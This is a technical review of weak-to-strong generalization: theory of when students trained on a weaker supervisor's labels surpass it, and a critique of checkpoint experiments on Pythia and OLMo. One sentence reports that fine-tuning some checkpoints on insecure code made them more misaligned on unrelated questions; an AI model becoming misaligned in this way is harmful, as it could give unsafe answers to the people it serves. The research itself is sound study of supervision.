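I + λ v vᵀ

The inputs therefore have variance 1 in every direction at right angles to v, and variance 1 + λ along v, which stands for the dominant concept in the pretraining data. The correct label is

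y = f(v* · x)

where v* is the target direction and f is a fixed non-linear function. All directions have length 1, so the dot product of two directions is their correlation, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The correlation between v and v*, written ρ, measures how relevant the dominant concept is to the task.

The supervisor gives each input x the label f(v_weak · x), where v_weak is a direction that correlates imperfectly with v*. Training takes one gradient step per example on the student's direction, w, to bring f(w · x) closer to the supervisor's label, then rescales w to length 1. The number of examples grows in proportion to d.

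Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis of N unlabelled inputs, each a list of d numbers. This method detects v only if λ is above √(d/N), which is 0.14 when N is 10,000 and d is 200. It also can't distinguish v from −v, so they choose whichever sign fits the weak labels better. With enough unlabelled data, the student starts close to v and has a correlation of about ρ with the target.

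This model of pretraining is narrow because the useful concept has to lie near the direction in which the inputs vary most. A language model might represent a concept along a low-variance direction because the concept helps predict text, as truth does in the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues.

### Starting from random weights

Two directions with correlation c are a distance √(2 − 2c) apart. The table applies this formula to a supervisor whose correlation with the target is 0.5 and to students with various starting points.

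| | Correlation with target | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Student with a random start | about 0 | 1.41 |
| Student | 0.1 | 1.34 |
| Student | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| Student | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Student | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Before it sees any labels, a student that starts at 0.7 is already closer to the target than its supervisor is, while a student that starts at 0.1 is still far from the target.

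A random direction in d dimensions typically has a correlation of about 1/√d with the target. If d is 4,096, that is only 0.016. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that training from such a start makes almost no progress. If w₀ is the starting direction and w_N the direction after N steps, then as d grows

| E‖w_N − v*‖² − ‖w₀ − v*‖² | → 0

where E denotes the average over the training examples. The student ends up about as far from the target as it began.

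The theorem covers only hard targets, for which the slope and the curvature of f both average to zero over the inputs. Such a target has no overall linear or quadratic trend to guide training at the start. An example is f(z) = z³ − 3z when v* · x has variance 1.

The failure occurs even when the labels are correct, so the cause is the model's inability to learn the concept at all, not label errors. The strong ceiling is then worse than the supervisor, which would make the denominator of performance gap recovered negative and the ratio meaningless. A checkpoint study has to rule out this case before interpreting the ratio.

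Whether a model learns the concept without pretraining also depends on the number of examples and the training method. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) cites earlier results on how many examples are enough. If the simplest trend in f has order p > 2, this kind of training needs roughly d^(p−1) examples. A cubic trend in 200 dimensions would need about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. When f is a polynomial, a suitable transformation of the labels can reduce the requirement to roughly d. So the concept can be learned without pretraining, though it may take a very large number of examples.

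### The pull towards the target

Near the target, training behaves differently. Yao and colleagues prove that there is a correlation τ above which every direction w satisfies

∇L(w) · (w − v*) ≥ μr² − φr

Here L is the average loss on the weak labels, ∇L is its gradient, and r is the distance from w to v*. The constant μ measures how strongly the loss on correct labels curves around the target, and φ limits how much the supervisor's errors can change the gradient. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so when the left side is positive, a small enough step brings the student closer to the target.

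The supervisor's errors matter most when the student is already close to the target. Suppose μ is 1 and φ is 0.3. At distance 0.6, the right side of the inequality is 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18, so the student moves towards the target. At distance 0.2, it is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, and the inequality no longer guarantees progress.

If the student starts inside this region, the supervisor's bias is small enough and the training steps are short enough, the student very probably stays inside. After T steps its average squared distance from the target is at most

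a(2 − 2τ) + (1 − a)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. The step size is δ/d, G limits the size of the gradients, and a = (1 − δμ/d)^T, which falls from 1 towards 0 during training. The bound therefore moves from the squared distance at the edge of the region to a floor. If τ is 0.7, the floor is 0.2 and a has fallen to 0.5, the bound is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is a distance of 0.63. Shorter steps reduce the part of the floor that contains δ. The part that contains φ comes from the supervisor's bias, and more labels from the same supervisor don't remove it.

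This bound does not show that training on weak labels makes a student overtake its supervisor. The supervisor's direction, v_weak, fits its own labels perfectly, so the gradient there is zero. If v_weak lies inside the region, substituting it for w in the inequality shows that φ/μ is at least the supervisor's distance from the target. The floor is then at least twice the square of that distance, which is too high to prove that the student does better. If v_weak lies outside the region, the student started closer to the target than its supervisor, so in this theorem the student's lead comes from pretraining and training on weak labels preserves it.

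The region that the proof guarantees is also tiny. It extends 0.6° to 6.1° from the target, depending on which of three example functions is used, whereas a supervisor with a correlation of 0.5 is 60° away. The largest region is for a smoothed version of the common ReLU function, which is not a hard target in this sense. Yao and colleagues argue from numerical measurements that the real region reaches to about 50°. In those measurements, the supervisor's bias was larger than the pull towards the target in all three settings, for example 0.29 against 0.25. The bias need not point directly away from the target, so the student might still improve, but the measurements don't show whether it does.

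### Students that start ahead and behind

The simulations use 200 dimensions and a supervisor with a correlation of 0.5. In one experiment, students with different starting correlations trained for 2,000 steps. The student that started at 0.1 never passed the supervisor. Those that started at 0.7 and 0.9 improved quickly, levelled off, and then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error. Yao and colleagues present this as evidence that good pretraining lets a student surpass its supervisor, but these two students were already ahead of the supervisor when the experiment began.

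Another experiment varied ρ from 0 to 1 and trained each student for only 30 steps. The student beat the supervisor only above a critical value of ρ. But any student that starts above 0.5 beats the supervisor without training, so the starting point alone may explain much of this effect.

A student that starts farther from the target than its supervisor is a better test of what the labels contribute. In a separate experiment, one such student began at 0.4, a distance of 1.10 from the target, and ended closer to it than the supervisor when the learning rate was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At very low learning rates the students barely moved, and above roughly 0.01 they all ended near a distance of 1.4, wherever they started.

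Averaging can explain how a student whose correlation with the target is 0.4 benefits from a supervisor at 0.5. Suppose the parts of their directions that don't point at the target are at right angles to each other. The direction halfway between them then has a correlation of (0.4 + 0.5)/√2.4 = 0.58 with the target, a distance of 0.92, because their errors partly cancel. If training moves the student roughly along the path from its starting point to v_weak, it passes through better directions than v_weak, which would also explain why stopping early helps. For a student that starts at zero correlation, the halfway direction has a correlation of only 0.35, so averaging gives it no advantage over the supervisor at that point.

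However, the simulated task is easier than the one in the theorem. The simulations use f(z) = z³ − 3z with λ = 15, which gives v* · x a variance of 1 + 15ρ² and f an average slope of 45ρ². Whenever ρ is nonzero, the target therefore has a linear trend, and raising ρ both improves the starting point and makes the concept easier to learn. As a result, the simulations can't isolate the benefit of a better starting point for a hard target.

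### Finding a direction inside a known subspace

Awano and Suzuki assume less about what the student gets from pretraining. In their model, the correct score for an input is a sum over several tasks, each of which depends on its own direction. For each task, pretraining has given the student an s-dimensional subspace, out of d dimensions, that contains the task's direction. The student doesn't yet have the direction itself, and its neurons for the target task point in random directions within that task's subspace.

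The supervisor is a small network trained on correct labels for the target task, and its neurons nearly match the task's direction. The student generates its own training inputs, almost all of which lie in the task's subspace, and the supervisor scores them. The algorithm limits each score z to a narrow range, replaces it with z·e^z, and trains the student on the result. If f is an even polynomial whose simplest trend is of order 4 or higher, this transformation exposes a quadratic trend that is easier to learn.

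The student then needs roughly s^(3/2) examples to find the direction. If d is 10,000, s is 100 and p is 4, that is about 1,000 examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Training the supervisor takes d^(p/2) · s^((p−2)/2) examples, or about 10 billion. Pretraining saves examples because the student only has to search 100 dimensions and its inputs contain little outside them.

Awano and Suzuki present this as an account of how fine-tuning makes latent knowledge more salient. But the theorem doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the target task, because it doesn't guarantee a lower alignment error than the supervisor's. It also requires an accurate supervisor, with errors of order 1/√s or less. The student's advantage is on the other tasks, whose directions it mostly keeps if they have enough neurons of their own. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct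 labels makes the student forget tasks that resemble the target. But that comparison also changes the inputs and removes the transformation of the scores, so weak labels may explain little of the difference.

This account suggests one way a concept could be elicited before it is linearly readable. If a checkpoint has learned the right subspace but not the right direction, a linear probe on the existing neurons might do poorly, but fine-tuning could still turn the neurons towards the target.

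### Skills that the supervisor lacks

In Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student and the supervisor each contribute something different. The correct label is the sum of an easy part and a hard part:

y = f_easy(x · β_easy) + f_hard(x · β_hard)

Only the easy part of the task has a linear trend. For example, holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language requires both general reasoning and vocabulary. Reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, so pretraining can supply it. The vocabulary is easier to learn but specific to this task.

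The supervisor starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on correct labels, which aligns its weights with the easy direction but not the hard one. The student's weights already contain the hard direction from pretraining, so the student only has to keep it while training on the supervisor's labels. After one step on those labels, its weights are aligned with both directions.

The proof concerns the directions in the student's first layer and doesn't show whether the student predicts better than the supervisor. It also covers only a single step, and Moniri and Hassani note that training for too long could erase the hard direction. For checkpoint studies, the theory implies that reporting a single onset for a composite task may be misleading. Weak labels might start to work when the hard part becomes available, even if a probe for the whole concept improves only after fine-tuning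 has added the easy part.

In a simpler model they do calculate the errors. Both student and supervisor are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights, but the student's penalty is weaker along a direction learned in pretraining. If this direction has correlation ζ with the target, the difference between the two errors is

student error − supervisor error = Δ − ζ²B

where Δ is the difference without the pretrained direction and B is never negative. The benefit of pretraining therefore grows with the square of the correlation. A direction at 0.9 provides more than three times the benefit of one at 0.5. When the supervisor had the best possible penalty, simulated students with a small ζ never beat it, but those with a large enough ζ did. So a gradual improvement in a representation can still produce a definite checkpoint at which the student first overtakes its supervisor.

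### Predicting the gain from two representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) ask in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* which of the supervisor's errors the student copies. Their student and supervisor have fixed representations, and training fits only a linear predictor on top of them. They separate each representation into a principal part, whose pattern in the training sample matches its pattern in the wider population, and a remainder that looks like noise. In their account, the principal part contains the main knowledge from pretraining.

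Let y be the list of correct labels for the n training examples. The matrices P_w and P_s approximately project a list of labels onto the patterns that the supervisor and the student can express with their principal parts. Xue and colleagues prove that the average squared gap between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling is close to

‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The factor (I − P_w)y is the part of the correct labels that the supervisor can't represent. Multiplying by P_s keeps only the portion of it that the student can represent. The student therefore copies the supervisor's omissions that fall within its own principal patterns, and the rest of the supervisor's error doesn't affect the student's predictions on new examples.

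They work through an example in which y has variance 1. The supervisor's useful feature is a noisy copy of y,

q = √0.6 · y + √0.4 · ζ

where ζ now stands for unrelated noise with variance 1. The student's useful feature is y itself. The best prediction from q is √0.6 · q, or about 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its squared error is 0.4² + 0.49² = 0.40. The student trains on these predictions, but its only useful feature is y, so on new examples it predicts 0.6y and its error is 0.4² = 0.16. It has copied the supervisor's underestimate of y but not the noise. With a ceiling error of zero, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

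This happens even if the student fits the noisy training labels almost perfectly. It can store the noise in the many unimportant dimensions of its representation, which have almost no effect on its predictions for new examples. Early stopping is therefore unnecessary here, whereas in the single-index simulations long training erased the gain.

A small gap between the student and its ceiling can also mean that both are useless. At an early checkpoint where the student's principal part contains no information about y, both predict roughly zero, so the gap vanishes. The formula predicts how much the student loses by learning from weak labels instead of correct ones. Researchers also need to know the ceiling's performance to predict whether the student beats its supervisor.

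Xue et al. turned the formula into a measure that needs no labels. It is the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list of labels. They kept the student fixed and compared many supervisors. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error when the supervisors were 150 small transformers labelling properties of molecules, 22 embedding models labelling moral judgements, and 28 smaller language models supervising a fully fine-tuned Qwen-7B student. In the Qwen experiment, the representation came from a simple approximation. The molecular supervisors had between 1 and 50 rounds of pretraining, but every student had finished pretraining. The experiments therefore support the theory's account of which errors spread, but leave open whether the measure can be used to tell when a student has had enough pretraining.

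### Gains without pretraining

Other results show that a student can beat its supervisor without any pretraining. In Moniri and Hassani's regressions with an ordinary penalty, neither model starts with a useful direction. A supervisor whose penalty is too weak fits noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove some of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty is already at or above the best value, the student can't beat the supervisor this way.

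Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, obtain a larger gain from networks in which the first layer stays random and only the output weights are trained. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and the best possible output weights for the correct labels. The student has infinitely many neurons, starts with output weights of zero and learns from the supervisor's predictions. The set-up follows earlier work by Medvedev and colleagues.

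The student learns some patterns much faster than others. After training time t, it has copied a share

1 − e^(−ψt)

of each pattern in the supervisor's predictions, where ψ is the pattern's learning speed. Suppose the target is a pattern with speed 1 and the supervisor's spurious patterns have speed 0.01. At time 5 the student has copied 99% of the supervisor's version of the target and only 5% of the spurious patterns. If training never stops, it copies everything and ends up identical to the supervisor.

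For simple targets and a wide enough supervisor, stopping training at the best time makes the student's error scale as the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is of order 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette also prove that no stopping time can do better than the square. These results are for formulas that approximate the networks. Applying them to the networks requires an assumption that simulations support. The gain can be smaller when the target mixes simple and complex patterns, because different parts need different stopping times.

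Related results cover other untrained students. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that learning from a supervisor can make the error of a random-feature model fall faster as resources grow. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves gains for a two-layer convolutional network that learns from a linear one. That student learns new features, so the effect isn't limited to models with a frozen first layer.

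Yao and colleagues reply that these results show what is possible in special settings, whereas pretraining is what makes weak-to-strong gains reliable in language models. They add that many other theories depend on pretraining implicitly. For example, some assume that a simple predictor on the student's fixed features can express the correct labels, which is plausible only if something has already produced good features. The reply is mathematically reasonable, because the results concern different problems. The single-index failure requires a hard target and a number of examples proportional to d. Oliveira and Paquette train on the whole population of inputs, and the patterns their student learns fastest include the target. Whether language models resemble the first case more than the second is an empirical question, which Yao and colleagues also investigate with Pythia and OLMo checkpoints.

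The two sides have much in common. In the example by Xue and colleagues, the error falls from 0.4 to its square, 0.16, just as in the random-feature networks. In both, the student keeps the part of the labels that points towards the target and discards the rest. Pretraining makes this possible in the example by giving the student a clean feature. In the random-feature networks, the architecture makes it possible because the target is faster to learn than the supervisor's mistakes, provided that training stops in time. The theories therefore support the condition that the correct concept must be easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's errors, which is weaker than a general rule that the representation must come first. Pretraining is one way to meet this condition, and for a hard concept with few labels it may be the only practical one.

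Checkpoint studies therefore need the untrained student as a control, and they need to find the best stopping time separately for it and for each later checkpoint. If a better representation lets the student learn faster, a fixed amount of fine-tuning could end before an early checkpoint has learned the concept but after a late one has begun to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

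## Training on weak labels at hundreds of checkpoints

The theories differ on whether a student needs pretraining before weak labels can help it. Yao and colleagues tested this by training students on weak labels, starting from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, so it provides most of the direct evidence on when weak labels start to work.

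Each example has a user's prompt and two replies, one preferred and one rejected. The preferences are based on helpfulness in the first dataset, single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF, and on harmlessness in the second, CAI-Harmless. The model has to pick the preferred reply, so random guessing is right half the time. This is reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues found weak labels least useful. Their students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and almost never more than 20%.

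A linear layer on top of the language model gives each reply a score. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), an earlier study with the same first author, uses the logistic function to convert the difference between the two scores into a probability that the first reply is better. If the replies score 1.2 and 0.4, that probability is 0.69.

Yao and colleagues divided each dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples. They trained a supervisor, such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B, on correct labels for the first set and used it to label the second. They then trained the students on those weak labels and used the third set for testing. Each student trained on its 4,000 examples once, in batches of 16, for a total of 250 updates. They averaged the results over five random seeds. If they ran every checkpoint on both datasets with every seed, they trained 4,710 students.

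### When the students start to succeed

In both model families and on both datasets, accuracy was poor at the earliest checkpoints, then rose and fluctuated around a plateau. For Pythia-6.9B, Yao and colleagues say that weak-to-strong generalization essentially fails at the first 15 checkpoints. The schedule published by Biderman and colleagues gives the training step and token count for each checkpoint.

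| Pythia checkpoint | Step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 15th | 4,000 | 8.4 billion | 2.8% |
| 50th | 39,000 | 81.8 billion | 27.3% |
| 154th | 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

So weak labels begin to work somewhere after step 4,000. In the same model, probes for subject number are close to their best performance at step 512, but the truth probe of Ravfogel and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.65 at step 5,000. Preference between replies is a different concept from both, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of the order in which concepts become linearly readable.

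OLMo's checkpoints are harder to convert. Yao and colleagues say they took the first 100 and then every fifth one up to the 962nd. That makes about 270 checkpoints, not 317, so it is unclear exactly which ones they used.

The early students were also not yet strong models as Burns and colleagues used the term, since they ranked models by pretraining compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens. Yao and colleagues draw the supervisor's accuracy as a single horizontal line, which suggests that they used the finished Pythia-1B throughout. By step 4,000, Pythia-6.9B had used only about a fifth as much compute as that supervisor, and it didn't catch up until about step 21,000. A student with less pretraining compute than its supervisor can be expected to have trouble beating it. The student would probably have beaten a weaker supervisor earlier in pretraining.

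### Whether the rise is a phase transition

Yao and colleagues call the change a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change in behaviour at some threshold. But they also write that accuracy "progressively improves as pre-training continues", which describes a gradual rise. A student whose accuracy rises gradually still switches from below the supervisor's accuracy to above it when it crosses that fixed level. Suppose the student scores 60%, 64%, 68% and 72% at four successive checkpoints. Weak-to-strong generalization appears at the third checkpoint if the supervisor scores 66% and at the fourth if it scores 70%, although the student improves by the same four points each time.

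The choice of horizontal axis also affects how sudden the rise looks. The first 15 checkpoints cover only 2.8% of training, but they take up about 10% of an axis that spaces checkpoints evenly. On a logarithmic axis running from step 1 to the end of training, they would take up 70%. Pythia has only three checkpoints between steps 512 and 4,000, so a brief jump in that interval would be hard to distinguish from a steady climb.

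To justify the term, researchers could test whether a curve with a sharp break fits the results better than a smooth one, and whether the rise gets narrower in larger models. The theory of Yao and colleagues predicts a sharp threshold only when the number of dimensions is very large. The experiment has only one student size and one pretraining run per family, and its five seeds vary only the training on weak labels. Researchers could use the PolyPythias runs to measure how much the date varies between pretraining seeds, though only for smaller models.

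### Why the plateau fluctuates

Yao and colleagues attribute the late fluctuation to errors in the weak labels. In their theorem, the supervisor's bias sets a lower bound on the student's error, and they suggest that the later students are stuck near this bound.

The theorem, however, describes successive updates to one student, whereas neighbouring points on the curves are separate students, each trained from its own checkpoint for the same number of updates. The theorem might explain why none of these students becomes perfect, but it doesn't predict that one checkpoint should give a better student than the next. The performance of the linear probes in the same study also rises and then fluctuates, even though they train on correct labels, so errors in the weak labels can't be the whole explanation.

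The checkpoints themselves may differ in how well they generalise. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo 3 checkpoints a series of sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer was not 4. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced such swings but did not remove them.

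The swings also affected fine-tuning. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure code, some became more misaligned on unrelated questions and others became slightly safer. But the swings would explain little of the fluctuation here if choosing between two replies behaves like the ordinary benchmarks, where accuracy stayed steady. Training on correct labels at the same late checkpoints would help show whether the weak labels are responsible, because any fluctuation they cause should then mostly disappear.

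The plateau may also come from the small number of labels rather than from the model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted truth probes to OLMo 3 checkpoints with up to a million labels. With the full million, the error for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 at step 10,000 to 0.151 at the end of the main phase of pretraining, then to 0.105 after the second phase. The 32-billion-parameter model also kept improving after the main phase. Truth is a different concept from a preference between replies, but the result shows that a representation can keep improving late in training. A student with only 4,000 noisy labels might not benefit from those improvements.

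### How closely the students follow the probes

To find out whether weak labels work once a concept is linearly readable, Yao and colleagues fitted probes to the last token's hidden state at every layer and checkpoint. They fitted the probes on 80% of the examples, tested them on the other 20%, and mainly report results for the last layer.

The probes, as Yao and colleagues describe them, classify one text at a time, whereas the students compare two replies. Suppose the preferred and rejected replies score 3 and 2 for an easy question, and 1 and 0.5 for a hard one. Comparing the replies gives the right answer for both questions, but the best single threshold classifies only three of the four replies correctly. Probe accuracy can therefore understate how well the hidden states support a comparison.

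Yao and colleagues then compared student accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints with probe accuracy and with the model's loss on held-out text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for, and the rank correlation, which depends only on how the checkpoints rank on each measure. The rank correlations for loss are negative because a lower loss is better.

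| Model and dataset | Probe R² | Loss R² | Probe rank correlation | Loss rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probes predict the success of weak labels substantially better than loss does, but of the two model families, the advantage is clear only in Pythia, where it holds by both R² and rank. In OLMo, loss does as well as the probe by R² on HH-RLHF and better by rank on CAI-Harmless.

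R² also disadvantages loss as a predictor by assuming a straight-line relationship. An untrained model that spreads its predictions evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. Loss falls fastest in the first few hundred steps, while the students are still failing, and much more slowly once they start to improve. A straight line fits that pattern badly even if loss is a good predictor of when weak labels start to work.

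One of the reported figures may also be wrong. With equal numbers of checkpoints, a larger R² must have a smaller p-value. But for Pythia's loss, the R² of 0.37 has a p-value of 0.00036, while the R² of 0.26 has a smaller p-value of 0.00015. The R² of 0.37 may have been computed from fewer than 50 checkpoints.

### What a shared rise can produce

Eleven of the 50 Pythia checkpoints in these correlations come from the first 0.4% of training. These early checkpoints do badly at almost everything, so almost any two abilities that develop by step 39,000 will correlate across the full set.

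A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose probe accuracy and student accuracy both average 0.50 at the first 15 checkpoints and 0.70 at the other 35, and vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.02. Probe accuracy then does not predict student accuracy within either group, but across all 50 checkpoints R² is about 0.91 and the rank correlation is about 0.63.

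These values are close to the ones for Pythia. Two curves that simply rise at about the same time could produce the rank correlation of 0.60 on HH-RLHF. The higher correlation of 0.76 on CAI-Harmless may reflect some further agreement, but two curves that climb gradually together would also produce it. The p-values, as small as about 10⁻²⁵, don't help decide between these explanations because they are calculated as if the 50 checkpoints were independent, when each one continues training from the last.

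The weaker correlations for OLMo fit this explanation. A study by He and colleagues excluded the April 2024 release of OLMo-7B because it has fewer checkpoints before step 1,000 than OLMo-2. If Yao and colleagues used that release, their first 50 OLMo checkpoints include fewer almost untrained models, which reduces the contrast that raises the correlation in Pythia.

Pythia's 104 checkpoints after the first 50 would provide a better test, because by then both curves have mostly stopped rising. If linear readability determines how well weak labels work, a dip in probe accuracy should come with a dip in student accuracy. Researchers could also correlate the changes in the two accuracies between neighbouring checkpoints, which removes most of the shared trend, or check whether probe accuracy helps predict student accuracy once the step number is known.

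Yao and colleagues suggest that measures like probe accuracy could one day predict, before fine-tuning, whether weak labels will work. However, their probe needs correct labels, and people use weak supervision because they don't have enough correct labels. Xue and colleagues' measure compares the student's and supervisor's representations without labels, so it would be more practical than the probe if it also worked across checkpoints.

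### Whether the students were themselves probes

The meaning of the correlation also depends on which weights the training changed. In the main text, Yao and colleagues describe a linear layer attached to a "frozen backbone", so only this layer learned from the weak labels. In the appendix, they say they fine-tuned the models and compare this to a non-linear form of probing that moves through the model's parameters.

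If the language model was frozen, each student was a linear probe fitted to noisy labels. The probe fitted to correct labels would then be roughly the student's strong ceiling, so any correlation between the two would result largely from the setup.

To see how large this built-in correlation can be, suppose that each hidden state has 4,096 numbers with variance 1, and that the averages for two equally common classes are a distance s apart. A simple classifier estimates the two averages from 4,000 labelled examples and uses the difference between them as its direction. If a random share η of the labels are wrong, its accuracy is approximately

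accuracy = Φ(s · c / 2), where c = as / √(a²s² + 4p/n) and a = 1 − 2η

Here p is the number of dimensions, n is the number of examples, c is the correlation between the estimated and true directions, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table compares correct labels with labels from a supervisor that is right 75% of the time.

| Distance s between the classes | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with weak labels |
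|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 55% |
| 2 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 81% |
| 4 | 96% | 92% |

The R² between the two accuracy columns is 0.98. The separation grows smoothly, but the student's accuracy still passes its supervisor's 75% between s = 2 and s = 3. Averaging of random errors could therefore produce both the correlation and the crossing with a frozen model. Real supervisors make more systematic errors, which would weaken the relationship but not remove it.

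Some details suggest that Yao and colleagues did fine-tune the whole model. Their learning rate, 0.00001, is typical of full fine-tuning. When Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen models, they used a rate 100 times higher and went through the data 200 times. Yao and colleagues also say their experiments took months of computation. With a frozen model, they could have computed the hidden states once per checkpoint and then trained all the linear layers with little further computation.

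If they did train the whole model, the correlation is more informative, because the students could have succeeded without a linearly readable concept at the start. The shared rise would still affect it. Such students could also draw on information from earlier layers, so they might be able to use the concept at checkpoints where a probe on the last layer can't yet read it. Yao and colleagues fitted probes to every layer, so they could check whether a middle layer predicts the students' success better.

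### Why early students might fail

Students before step 4,000 may fail because the labels are too poor for them to find a concept they already have, or because they can't do the task even with correct labels. In the second case, we can learn little about weak supervision from the failure. The strong ceiling separates these cases, as two invented checkpoints illustrate.

| | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | Performance gap recovered |
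|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 70% | 62% | 63% | 1.14 |
| Checkpoint B | 70% | 62% | 80% | −0.80 |

The students trained on weak labels at checkpoints A and B are equally accurate, but only checkpoint B shows a failure of elicitation. At checkpoint A, training on correct labels improves accuracy barely more than training on weak ones. The performance gap recovered is not meaningful there, because the ceiling (the accuracy reached with correct labels) is below the supervisor's accuracy.

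Yao and colleagues trained strong ceiling models, but their curves over pretraining show only the student and the supervisor. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), which has the same first author, plots the ceilings next to the students for finished Pythia models on the same two kinds of preference. Making the same plot for successive checkpoints would also test Yao and colleagues' theory. If too little pretraining is the obstacle, the ceiling should start low and rise with the student. If the ceiling rises much earlier than the student, label noise is the more likely obstacle.

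Yao and colleagues also gave every student the same 250 updates, which may be too few for the early checkpoints and too many for the late ones. In Burns and colleagues' reward modelling experiments, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse well before the end of the first pass through the data. Using correct labels to choose the best stopping point typically raised the performance gap recovered by about five percentage points.

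On CAI-Harmless, a student could also score well and still count as a failure. In *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the fully pretrained Pythia-70M reached 92.45% on this dataset when trained on correct labels, and the larger Pythia models did better. If the Pythia-1B supervisor was at least that accurate in the checkpoint experiment, a student at 90% would have failed to beat it, and a ceiling of 100% would have been less than eight points above it. The small model's high score also suggests that the preferred replies may share a simple feature, such as the wording of a refusal. Yao and colleagues report no lexical baseline that would rule this out, so the rise on this dataset may not show when the models acquired a concept of harm.

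An experiment on image classifiers suggests a way to distinguish a low ceiling on accuracy from sensitivity to bad labels. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) simulated human annotators with different error rates and trained networks on their labels, some from random weights and some pretrained on photographs. On cats and dogs and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the pretrained networks were more accurate and tended to lose less accuracy as the labels got worse. On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images, pretraining didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because features learned from photographs help little there.

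Repeating this at each language-model checkpoint would require training students on labels with several error rates, starting from zero. If students from later checkpoints were more accurate by about the same amount at every error rate, pretraining would mainly have made the task easier to learn. If the gap between early and late checkpoints widened as the labels got worse, pretraining would also have made the students less sensitive to a weak supervisor's mistakes.

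## Correct labels and rewards applied to early checkpoints

Several groups have trained partly pretrained models with correct supervision, and their results give a rough upper bound on what models can learn from weak labels. If a checkpoint can't learn a task from correct labels, it is unlikely to learn it from the same number of labels with errors. Success is harder to interpret because a model can learn the task from the correct labels rather than during pretraining, as models with random weights did when Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fine-tuned them to tag parts of speech.

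These experiments test abilities such as solving arithmetic word problems, answering exam questions and playing chess. Nobody has shown that any of these abilities corresponds to a single linear direction. The experiments therefore identify when training on a task begins to help, which may differ from when a linear probe begins to succeed.

### Fine-tuning on correct labels

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, wanted to predict when future models would beat chance on a task, using only models that could not yet do so. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured how far each checkpoint had come by its pretraining loss L, and fitted

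accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the accuracy before the ability appears, E is the loss at which it appears, and A is how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls below E. Suppose E is 1.8 when the model is prompted with a few examples and 2.0 after fine-tuning. A checkpoint with a loss of 1.9 will then fail when prompted but will have begun to improve when fine-tuned.

Fine-tuning did raise E, so the ability appeared at earlier checkpoints, and the shift was similar for all three model sizes. Adding fine-tuning examples raised E further, roughly according to

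E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the number of examples in a prompt predicts when prompting will start to work. On four tasks the predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true value, and some of them held for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

The earliest checkpoint at which fine-tuning works therefore depends on the number of labels. A checkpoint that fails with a few thousand weak labels might succeed with many more. This dependence suggests that the model learns some of the ability from the labels, although extra examples could also help elicit an ability it already has.

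In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) prompted checkpoints of OLMo-1B with four examples per task. Performance rose early in pretraining and then levelled off on some datasets, but never rose on others, including MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and XSum (summarizing news articles). Fine-tuning helped most on tasks the model had not learned from pretraining alone, and some benefits of further pretraining became visible only after fine-tuning. Flat performance under prompting can therefore hide changes that matter for elicitation.

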